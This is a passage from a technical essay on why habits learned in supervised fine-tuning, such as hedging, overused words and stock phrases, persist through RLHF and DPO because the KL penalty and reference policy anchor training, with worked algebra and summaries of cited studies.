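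Frequency in the demonstrations can't fully explain this, since "serendipity" occurs in only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those examples, a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, but only 21 times. For ordinary categories, Parikh found that the pretrained model already ranked the popular answer first among the likely candidates in 68% of cases. SFT left that figure unchanged but concentrated more probability on the favorites. Imitation can evidently strengthen a preference from pretraining as well as copy one from the demonstrations. Part of the jump may also come from the pretrained model's difficulty answering requests at all. One-word answers are also weak evidence about the style of a whole paragraph.

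The evidence on broader style is less clear. Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT leaves the most stable signature, because removing their style component from the Tülu SFT checkpoint cut Pangram's detection rate by 51 to 59 points in three of five kinds of text. After DPO and after the final stage, removing it made almost no difference in those three. But this test measures how easily one component can be removed, not how strong the style is, and Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's output. In OLMo, removal at the SFT stage often raised detection slightly, so the conclusion rests largely on one model family.

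Tuning can also suppress a habit. In a small test reported in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays with four em dashes and 28 pieces of Markdown formatting. The tuned version wrote ten with no em dashes and five pieces of formatting. The tuned version had gone through all of Meta's later training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

### Habits that raters reward

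Demonstrations are only one source of style. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed several unknown factors, including the density of the cannonball, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might break or be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this overhedging came partly from their instruction to labelers to reward epistemic humility, which led labelers to tend to favor answers that hedged and the reward model to learn to do the same.

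They suspected this but did not test it. Their instructions also guided the people who wrote the demonstrations, so the model could have learned some of the hedging during SFT. Comparing the SFT model with the final one on the same questions would help show whether it did.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) make a similar case about vocabulary. They had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue about 9,850 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the pretrained version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The tuned model had gone through both SFT and preference training, so we can't tell from this difference alone which stage caused it. Juzek and Ward assumed that SFT was not the cause, but the later results on word choice make that assumption harder to accept.

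Their experiment with people is better evidence. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired those with few of the overused words against those with many, keeping length about equal. Participants from countries where AI companies often recruit raters chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgments. That corresponds to a difference of only about 0.1 in a reward model's score, but preference training can apply the same small preference across many responses.

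For "nuanced", by contrast, raters chose the version with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time, even though its use had grown most. The sample of pairs is small, but raters' tastes may not account for every overused word.

Phrasing can affect a reward model's score. Peng and colleagues rewrote optional uses of "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X" and scored both versions with five reward models. Excluding ties, three models gave the original a higher score in 68% to 77% of comparisons, while one tended to score the rewrite higher. In the public preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the construction was also 15% and 27% more common, respectively, in preferred answers than in rejected ones. That is consistent with the rise after DPO, but only retraining on altered data could establish the cause.

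A style can spread through preference data even when nobody prefers it. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) paired reference answers, labeled as preferred, with a model's own answers, labeled as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in features such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO on these pairs in effect treated the preferred answers as demonstrations. It did not improve accuracy, because it also lowered the probability of correct answers whose style differed from the reference.

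### Habits passed from one model to the next

Developers now often use model-written responses as demonstrations, which makes it harder to tell whether a habit came from demonstrations or from raters. Vicuna, one of the imitation-only models in the comparison by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which had already been through preference training. Vicuna could therefore pick up a habit that ChatGPT's raters had rewarded, even if no rater saw Vicuna's output.

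OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces one such habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favor metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

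The habit then spread beyond that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain an unusual word, the model produces it more often, and some of those responses become SFT data for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to the list of unusual words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

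OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the faulty reward, but a new model can still learn to mention goblins from demonstrations that already contain them. If that model then becomes the reference policy, dropping the goblins adds to the KL penalty.

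## Why the penalty holds a flaw in place

Training balances the reward for dropping an inherited habit against the KL penalty for doing so, and the result can range from leaving the habit untouched to removing it almost completely. The penalized objective can be solved exactly in a few lines of algebra, and the solution shows where the balance lies.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and imagine that training can set the probability of each response freely. The objective is then

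Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

and the probabilities must sum to 1. If moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another raises the objective, the policy is not yet optimal. At the optimum, a little extra probability must therefore be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives its worth:

r(y) − β · ( ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ] + 1 )

The first term is the reward for y and the second is the added penalty. Setting the whole expression to the same constant for every response and solving for π(y), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does with a Lagrange multiplier, gives the optimal policy

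π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response starts with its reference probability as a weight, and the reward multiplies that weight. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

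Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels when we compare two of them. For any responses a and b,

ln [ π*(a) / π*(b) ] = ln [ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] + [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. The optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. The rule also holds for groups of responses with equal rewards, such as all the ways of saying "I don't know".

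In the earlier prompt with two responses, the reference policy produced "I don't know" 10% of the time, a log-odds of −2.20. Raising that to 90% takes a log-odds shift of 4.39, so at β = 0.02 the reward model must score "I don't know" 0.088 higher than the other response. This gap is larger than the 0.035 penalty for the same shift because the penalty rises faster the further the policy moves from the reference. With a gap of 0.044, the expected reward gained from a complete reversal would only equal the penalty. The policy does better by stopping at an even split, where it gains 0.018 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.010.

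Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. A prior deserves weight when it rests on relevant information, but the formula gives the reference policy full weight regardless. Suppose an SFT model answers 98% of questions because the people who wrote its demonstrations knew the answers. The formula gives that rate full weight, even though it is no evidence that the model knows the answers.

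They also show that maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence of π from π*. A flaw can therefore survive either because π* contains it or because training stops before π reaches π*. The calculations that follow mostly concern π*.

### One price for every change

The KL penalty is the same for a repair as for any other change of the same size. Lowering β to reduce the penalty for correcting a model's overconfidence therefore also reduces the penalty for every other departure from the reference by the same factor, including departures toward text that the reward model overrates.

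Suppose an SFT model answers an unfamiliar question 98% of the time, a log-odds of 3.89, and the reward model scores declining 0.2 higher than answering. By the log-odds rule, the optimal policy declines more than half the time once β falls below 0.2/3.89, or 0.051. Suppose also that a type of garbled response has a log-odds of −20 against normal text but scores 0.6 higher. It becomes more likely than normal text once β falls below 0.6/20, or 0.03. Any β between 0.03 and 0.051 fixes the overconfidence while keeping garbled text less likely than normal text. But if the reward model scores declining only 0.1 higher, the first threshold drops to 0.026, and no value of β does both.

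Even when a suitable range exists, developers have to find it by measuring both faults, and it changes whenever they retrain the reward model. They would like a penalty that is small for corrections to the model's confidence and large for any other change.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into one part that measures the change in the total probability of a correct response, and others that measure changes in the mix of correct responses and in the mix of incorrect ones. The first part grows as the policy becomes more accurate than the reference, even if nothing else about its responses changes, so the standard penalty discourages that gain in accuracy.

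### Whether to answer

The log-odds rule can make the penalty look harmless, because it allows large corrections when β is small. If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the log-odds of being correct rise by 1/β. At β = 0.1 they rise by 10, which takes a success rate of 1% to 99.6%.

In the example of the chemist whose birthplace could be any of twenty towns, if the SFT model gives each town a probability of 5%, the optimal policy names the right one 99.9% of the time. A network could memorize the rewarded answer to a training question, but for a new question about another chemist it has no information to distinguish the right town from the other nineteen. The formula assumes that training can adjust each response to each prompt separately, which is unrealistic for facts the model never learned. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues,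 2026) makes the related point that in problem solving, a model can often go from 90% to 100% success by concentrating on solutions it already produces, whereas raising a rate near zero requires it to learn new ways of reasoning.

What the model can learn to control on unfamiliar questions is whether to answer at all. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze a model reduced to this one choice. It has a gate that opens with probability σ(v), where v is the log-odds of answering. If the gate opens, the model gives whatever answer the reference policy would have given, and otherwise it abstains. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected score of answering is

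m = q − λ · (1 − q)

The penalty now applies only to the gate, since the content of the answers stays the same. Write v₀ for the reference policy's log-odds of answering. The slope of the objective with respect to v is

σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [ m − β · (v − v₀) ]

which is zero when

v = v₀ + m/β

This is the log-odds rule again, with answering and abstaining as the two options and m as the difference in reward.

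Suppose the reference policy answers 98% of the time, so that v₀ = 3.89, and λ = 1. If only 10% of the answers are right, m is −0.8. With β = 0.5, the log-odds of answering fall by 1.6, and the optimal policy still answers 91% of the time. With β = 0.1, they fall by 8, and the optimal policy answers only 2% of the time. The table also includes two weaker reward signals and a smaller β.

| Expected score of answering | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
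|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 91% | 2% | almost never |
| −0.2 | 97% | 87% | 0.2% |
| −0.02 | 98% | 98% | 95% |

InstructGPT used β = 0.02, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. In that range, the penalty only preserves the habit of answering if the rewards for answering and abstaining are nearly equal. Che and colleagues prove more generally that, as β shrinks, the optimal policy makes the right choice on every question except those whose expected score lies in a narrow band around zero, with a width proportional to β. For a reference policy that answers 98% of the time, the band at β = 0.02 runs from −0.078 to 0.

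An expected score that close to zero can come from questions on which the model is right about half the time, where answering does little harm. It can also come from raters who miss errors. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and raters recognize a share c of its false answers and mark the rest as correct. The expected score of answering is then 1 − 1.8c. If the raters catch every error, the score is −0.8. If they catch more than 60%, the policy declines more often than it answers. If they catch 57%, the score is about −0.02, and the policy still answers 95% of the time. If they catch less than 56%, the score is positive, so the reward favors false answers and the penalty keeps the policy from giving even more of them.

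So at β = 0.02, the penalty is what keeps the policy answering most of the time only if raters catch between 56% and 60% of the errors. Raising β to 0.1 widens that range to 56–77%. These figures depend on the scoring rule and how often the model is right, but the range is narrow whenever β is small.

The gate model leaves out changes in the wording of answers, which can affect how often the policy answers. For whole responses, Che and colleagues subtract the divergence within answers minus the divergence within abstentions from the log-odds of answering. In the table, the policy answers 87% of the time when m = −0.2 and β = 0.1. If other training has moved the content of its answers 3 nats from the reference, that figure drops to 25%, because abstaining avoids the penalty on changed answers. Changes to abstentions can have the opposite effect. A model that learns to decline more helpfully,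 by explaining what it is unsure of and where to look, incurs a penalty on the new wording whenever it declines, which pushes it toward answering.

The equation for v also assumes that each question has its own gate. In a real network, questions share weights, and under some conditions the same scoring rule pushes the model toward abstaining on every question.

### Habits that recur within a response

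A false assertion may depend on a single choice of token, but a stock phrase can appear many times in one response. Cutting such a phrase from 90% to 10% at one place adds 1.76 nats of divergence, as in the two-response example. If the response has ten such places and the choices are independent, the total is 17.6 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.035 units of reward for one place and 0.35 for ten. Whether the correction increases reward minus penalty depends on how the response's single score changes with repetition.

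If every use of the phrase lowers the score by the same amount, the log-odds rule applies at each place separately. A drop of 0.044 per use lowers the phrase's probability from 90% to 50%, and a drop of 0.088 lowers it to 10%. With either drop, labelers comparing two responses that differ by one use of the phrase would choose each about half the time.

The outcome is different if the score depends only on whether the phrase appears at all. The reference policy produces a clean response, one that avoids the phrase at all ten places, with a probability of one in ten billion, a log-odds of −23. Under the optimal policy, clean responses become as common as the others only when they score 0.46 higher, which corresponds to a 61% preference. With a gap of 0.40 in score, fewer than 5% of the optimal policy's responses are clean, and the rest still use the phrase about nine times each. With a gap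 of 0.50, about 88% are clean. Training would have trouble finding the clean responses, since cutting the phrase from nine uses to eight doesn't raise the score.

The assumption that choices are independent also matters. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared tokens, and their results suggested that a few early choices set much of a reply's style. If the reference policy also writes the rest of the reply more plainly once an opening phrase is dropped, the trained policy is penalized only for dropping the phrase. Correcting layout and tone may therefore incur a smaller penalty than removing a favorite word that the reference would use in any kind of text.

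Raters may also prefer the flaw. Juzek and Ward measured a slight preference for overused words, worth about 0.1 in reward, which multiplies the odds by 148 at β = 0.02. If the reference model wrote abstracts full of these words 1% of the time, the optimal policy would do so 60% of the time. A low β therefore greatly amplifies a slight preference, and here a higher β would help preserve the reference model's plainer style.

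### Where the reward makes no distinction

If two responses have the same reward, the second term of the log-odds rule is zero whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) highlights this case because it is common in training on problems with checkable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. Lowering β does not make a correct solution that is rare in the reference policy more likely relative to a frequent one. The paper addresses the loss of varied solutions, but the result applies equally to habits of style.

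Suppose 60% of an SFT model's correct solutions to a math problem begin with "Here are", and the reward depends only on the final answer. The optimal policy solves the problem more often, but 60% of its correct solutions still begin with "Here are". The mix of wrong answers doesn't change either, so a wrong answer that made up a third of the SFT model's errors still makes up a third of the errors that remain. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves both results for rewards of this kind.

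Setting β to zero removes the penalty for departing from the reference model's habits. Any mix of the responses tied for the highest reward is then optimal, so the final style depends on the initial weights and the training algorithm.

The same analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues shows why a very low β is risky when rewards differ even slightly. The odds of one response over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and at β = 0.001 a difference of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. The optimal policy then almost always produces the top-scoring response, even if it scores higher only because of noise in the reward model.

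### A perfect reward model

Imperfect reward models are only one reason that inherited flaws survive. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warned that a model's biases can persist through RLHF. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that the penalty carries over the reference model's bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences exactly.

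They set a particular goal: if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should recommend apples over oranges 70% of the time. With a perfect reward model, the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of people's preference. At β = 1, the log-odds rule becomes

policy's log-odds = reference's log-odds + people's log-odds

The optimal policy matches people's preferences only if the reference recommends both fruits equally often, so that its log-odds are zero. If the reference recommends apples 80% of the time, the optimal policy recommends them 90% of the time. The optimal policy's rate falls to 37% if the reference recommends apples 20% of the time, and most of its recommendations then go against the majority.

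Changing β can't correct this in general. If the reference already recommends apples 80% of the time, any additional reward for apples raises that share, so every positive β overshoots 70%. If the reference starts at 20%, a β of 0.38 gives the right result for this pair, but another pair of options would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues also show that when β is below 1, the policy exaggerates the majority's preference even if the reference is neutral. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same mathematical family, the f-divergences, doesn't help either, because the solution still contains the reference probability as a factor.

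Matching the spread of human opinion is a sensible goal for matters of taste, but the wrong one for false assertions. If 70% of raters prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented birthplace, the model should decline every time, so it helps that a low β exaggerates the raters' preference. In both cases, the proof shows that the reference's odds multiply the result, however good the reward model is. How much this matters depends on how large the reward gap is compared with β, as it did for the gate.

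Xiao and colleagues tested standard RLHF on two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They generated two responses to each test prompt and measured the mismatch between the policy's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's preference, with zero meaning a perfect match. For Llama, the mismatch rose from 1.53 at β = 0.1 to 1.98 at β = 0.5 and 2.23 at β = 1, as expected if a stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's bias. For OPT, it stayed between 1.16 and 1.20.

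These experimental results only weakly support the theory, though the proof doesn't depend on them. The experiments divided the reward scores by β, so the preferences the policy had to match also changed with β. The measure compares the probabilities of two exact texts, and a longer text usually has a far lower probability whatever opinion it expresses. For most pairs, the reference policy's preference was close to 0 or 1, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is partly due to length.

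### Behavior the reference almost never shows

Imitation can produce a model that almost never does the right thing. The penalty for eliminating a flaw grows as the alternatives become rarer in the reference policy, but it grows slowly. If the reference shows the flaw with probability p, removing it completely requires a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − p), which is 3.9 nats when p is 98% and 9.2 nats when p is 99.99%. At β = 0.02, the reward gap needed to make the alternatives as common as the flaw is 0.078 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Making the alternatives ten times rarer again adds only 0.046 to the gap.

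The exception is a probability of exactly zero, which no reward can raise. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy settles on the best of the responses the reference can produce. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so this exception seldom applies literally.

A reference policy learned from demonstrations can cause problems when it is too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment outside language, where the reference policy predicts an average action and a spread around it. The researchers fixed the average at a level that reached 60% of the best performance and varied only the spread. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded and training became unstable. Smaller spreads slowed or prevented learning.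 The penalty rises much faster there than in a language model, because the log-probability of an action under a bell curve falls with the square of its distance from the average, divided by the variance. Still, an SFT model that puts nearly all its probability on its habits anchors training to them more strongly than one that shows the same habits less consistently.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) raises a similar objection to the penalty when training language models to reason. The penalty on a token grows without limit as the token's reference probability approaches zero, so it can overwhelm the reward and keep the policy away from new lines of reasoning. A single rare token seldom has this effect at a low β. At β = 0.02, producing a token with a reference probability of one in ten billion reduces the reward by 0.46 units. But a new line of reasoning may need many unlikely tokens, and their penalties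 add up, as they do for a repeated phrase.

*CARE-RFT* reports that training without the penalty produced larger gains on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, but that the penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. The reference policy's confidence was worth keeping in that case, but the penalty would also have preserved the overconfidence of a badly calibrated reference policy.

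When the right response is very rare, sampling can become an obstacle before the penalty does. Suppose the right response starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 0.5 higher than the usual one. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the right response more than 99.99% of the time. But training rewards only responses that the policy samples. If the right response stayed at one in a million, a run of 256,000 episodes, the length of InstructGPT's training, would have a 77% chance of never sampling it. The flaw would then survive with or without a penalty, unless training on related responses first made the right one more common.

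## The same anchor inside direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives its method, DPO, from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs and has no separate KL penalty, but its loss still includes the reference policy.

### The DPO loss

The log-odds rule gives the optimal policy for a known reward. Solved for the reward, it becomes

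r(a) − r(b) = β · ( ln [ π*(a) / π*(b) ] − ln [ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] )

A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for which that policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression into the loss for training reward models, which needs only the difference between two scores. For one pair, let v be the policy's log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, and let v₀ be the reference policy's. The DPO loss is then

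−ln σ( β · (v − v₀) )

The loss falls as v rises above v₀, whatever v₀ is. It does not depend on whether the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability (v > 0).

The gradient with respect to v has size β · σ(−β · (v − v₀)). The second factor is the pair's weight, which lies between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as larger when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and they found that training without it could make the model degenerate. But the implied rewards depend on v relative to v₀, so they can be in the right order while the policy still produces the rejected response more often than the preferred one.

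Suppose the preferred response is "I don't know", the rejected one is an invented birthplace, and the SFT model gives the birthplace 100 times the probability. Then v₀ is −4.61. Training starts from the SFT model, so v equals v₀, the expression inside σ is zero and the weight is 0.5. The table shows how the values for this pair change as the policy improves.

| Policy's odds, birthplace to "I don't know" | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 | Weight, β = 1 |
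|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At β = 1, the loss has fallen by 86% when the policy still gives the invented birthplace ten times the probability of the preferred answer. When the two are equally likely, the pair has a fiftieth of its original weight in the gradient, compared with three quarters at β = 0.1. The gradient is also multiplied by β, so a larger β makes the initial gradient larger. However, Adam and similar optimizers rescale gradients and largely cancel a constant factor, so the main remaining difference is the pair's weight relative to other pairs.

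With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as v rises, so enough training would correct any ranking. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that when raters disagree, the optimum follows the log-odds rule, with the raters' log-odds as the reward gap. If 80% of raters prefer "I don't know", the optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes it about 10,000 times as likely as the birthplace. At β = 1, the birthplace stays 25 times as likely as "I don't know", however long training lasts.

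### The gradient starvation claim

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* argues that DPO can hardly learn responses that are very rare under the reference policy. If the preferred response is rare and the rejected one is not, v₀ is strongly negative. The expression inside σ is then large even when v is about zero, so the weight is close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. The paper's term for this is gradient starvation.

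The algebra is right, but it doesn't describe the start of training. A policy with v near zero gives the two responses similar probabilities. When training starts from the reference, as it normally does in DPO, v starts at v₀ and every pair has an initial weight of 0.5, however rare its preferred response. Starvation can set in only once the policy is far from the reference on that pair, so it could be present from the first step only if training started from a model other than the reference.

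It also depends on β. The weight drops to 0.01 once v exceeds v₀ by 4.6/β, which is 4.6 nats at β = 1, 46 at β = 0.1 and 460 at β = 0.01. For the birthplace pair, neither of the two smaller values of β would cause starvation before the ranking is correct. They could for long responses, whose log-probabilities can differ by hundreds of nats.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, describe the order of events correctly in their version of the argument. They study models that describe images and sometimes mention things that aren't there. When GPT-4V corrects such a description, the corrected text may be very improbable under the reference model. The preference pair containing the correction starts with a weight of 0.5, but that weight can fall toward zero before the correction becomes likely enough for the model to produce.

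Like an explicit penalty, DPO rules out a response only if its reference probability is exactly zero. Yang and colleagues overstate this when they say that DPO can never learn a preferred response whose reference probability is near zero, and *P²-DPO* (2026) repeats the claim.

Some of the pairs that Chen and colleagues list as hardest to learn also don't fit the starvation account. In one, a user says they will check a review site before choosing a VPN service. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gave the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. Two other pairs had gaps of 423 and 419 nats. At the best checkpoints, the average losses on the three pairs were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.69. A loss above 0.69 means that v has fallen below v₀ and that the weight is above one half.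 The policy therefore shifted toward the rejected responses even though these pairs had large weights, presumably because of what it learned from other pairs.

### How often DPO corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data, then checked which response in each training pair had the higher probability. In the Pythia run, which they report in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

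They also tested four public chat models on pairs that several people had rated. The preferred response had the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. For each model, they calculated the share of pairs that the optimum of the objective would rank correctly over a range of β values, and the median was between 93% and 99%. This suggests that the wrong rankings survive mostly because training stops far short of the optimum, not because the optimum preserves them. The calculation is somewhat generous because it treated a preference as nearly certain when all four of a pair's raters agreed, which makes almost any reference ranking look correctable.

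A wrong ranking isn't always a flaw, either. The probability of a response shrinks with every token, and raters often prefer the longer response, as in the VPN example. Adjusting for length raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, still close to chance. The measure also compares only two given texts, and the model might never write either of them. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of generated responses rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference.

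Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tested whether the reference term hinders the correction of these rankings, a problem they call premature satisfaction. They replace v₀ with zero whenever it is negative, so the loss ignores the reference only on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. For the birthplace pair at β = 0.1, the weight would fall from 0.61 to 0.50, instead of from 0.50 to 0.39, by the time the two responses are equally likely.

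Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B from the same SFT model with ordinary DPO and with a version that removes the reference term on difficult pairs, using β = 0.01 and otherwise identical settings. The new model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for ordinary DPO, and an AI judge preferred its responses 55.9% of the time. The reference term therefore affected the results even at a low β. But removing it on the difficult pairs corrected only a modest number of additional rankings, and doing so does harm when the label is wrong and the reference model ranked the pair correctly.

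### The reference as a ceiling

The reference model in DPO is usually the model that training is meant to improve. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest that it may therefore limit how good the trained model can be. They varied β for two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with GPT-4's own and adjusts the score for length. The last two columns show results on held-out pairs.

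| β | Mistral score | Tülu 2 score | Mistral: v above v₀ | Mistral: v above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.6 | 8.5 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

At β = 0.1, the usual setting at the time, the policy had moved in the right direction on 71.8% of pairs but gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 49.5%. So it had improved on the reference but still ranked the two responses wrongly on at least 22% of pairs. Lowering β closed most of this gap.

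Mistral scored best at β = 0.01 and Tülu 2 at β = 0.02, so the customary anchor was too strong for both. But halving β from its best value made Tülu 2 worse than its SFT model, and halving it again made its output degenerate. Mistral's ranking accuracy was highest at β = 0.005, where its score had already dropped.

A weaker anchor also made responses longer, because the token that ends a response became less likely. That token lost more probability than any other common token, and the drop was larger at lower β. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss, the average Mistral response became more than three times as long as the SFT model's, compared with about 1.8 times for the best DPO run. Preserving the SFT model's tendencies in response length was useful in this setting, since the score was 12.8 without a reference and 16.3 with one.

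If the SFT model limits how good the trained model can become, using a better model as the reference should raise that limit. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference while still training the original SFT models. The table shows the best score across the β values tested.

| Model in training | SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
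|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family. The other strong reference gave worse results than using the SFT model as the reference, and with it Tülu 2 scored lower than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. However, they did not measure similarity directly, and four combinations are weak evidence. With the matching references, the best β rose to 1.0, as one would expect if those references needed less correction.

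Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, got a compatible reference by training the SFT model once on the preference data. They then trained the original SFT model on the same data, using the first result as the reference. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. If the new reference favors "I don't know" ten to one, the birthplace pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.67 at β = 0.1, and the weight is still 0.56 when the model being trained finds the two responses equally likely. If the first round failed to correct the pair, the second round doesn't give it this higher weight, so the method seems better suited to finishing corrections than to starting them.

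In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a small Qwen model with each of seven references and found that the choice among six of them made little difference. They see the reference mainly as a check on coherence and think most of the learning signal comes from the preference pairs. However, they measured how well the trained model ranked test pairs, and the results of Liu and colleagues show that a model can improve on that measure while its responses get worse.

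### Pairs from another model

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both responses in a pair come from the SFT model, so neither is likely to be extremely improbable under the reference. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, with responses to the same prompts from the model being trained. The reference's log-odds were closer to zero and less spread out for the model's own responses, so the reference had less influence on the loss.

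But a model's own responses tend to share its flaws, so a flaw can survive DPO because no preference pair contrasts it with an alternative. If an SFT model answers an unfamiliar question 98% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know", only about 4% of sampled pairs will contain one of each. In the other 96%, the raters' choice can't teach the model when to abstain. Yang and colleagues make the same point about image descriptions, where both responses may contain the same false claim.

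Another model can supply the missing alternative for every prompt, but this makes v₀ more negative. Whether it is worth doing seems to depend on how good the model being trained already is. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved a Mistral SFT model more than its own pairs did. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already had preference training, pairs from other models gave worse results than their own.

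When the pairs come from an unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. Yang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4V's corrections before running DPO, and hallucinations fell further than with DPO alone on the same 4,800 examples. The gain doesn't prove that vanishing weights were the obstacle, because the extra step itself trains the model on the corrections. This step is also supervised fine-tuning, which is safe when the facts are visible in an image, but the new reference could learn to guess when the model must answer from memory.

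The source of the rejected response matters too, but the evidence conflicts. Yang and colleagues argue that inserting artificial errors into a correct description helps little, because the model wouldn't have made those errors. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that a model can learn more from another model's mistakes than from its own. They trained Qwen2.5 models to write code, with GPT-4o's working solutions as the preferred responses and failed solutions as the rejected ones. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of test problems when the failures came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Failures also worked better when the reference model was less likely to produce them.

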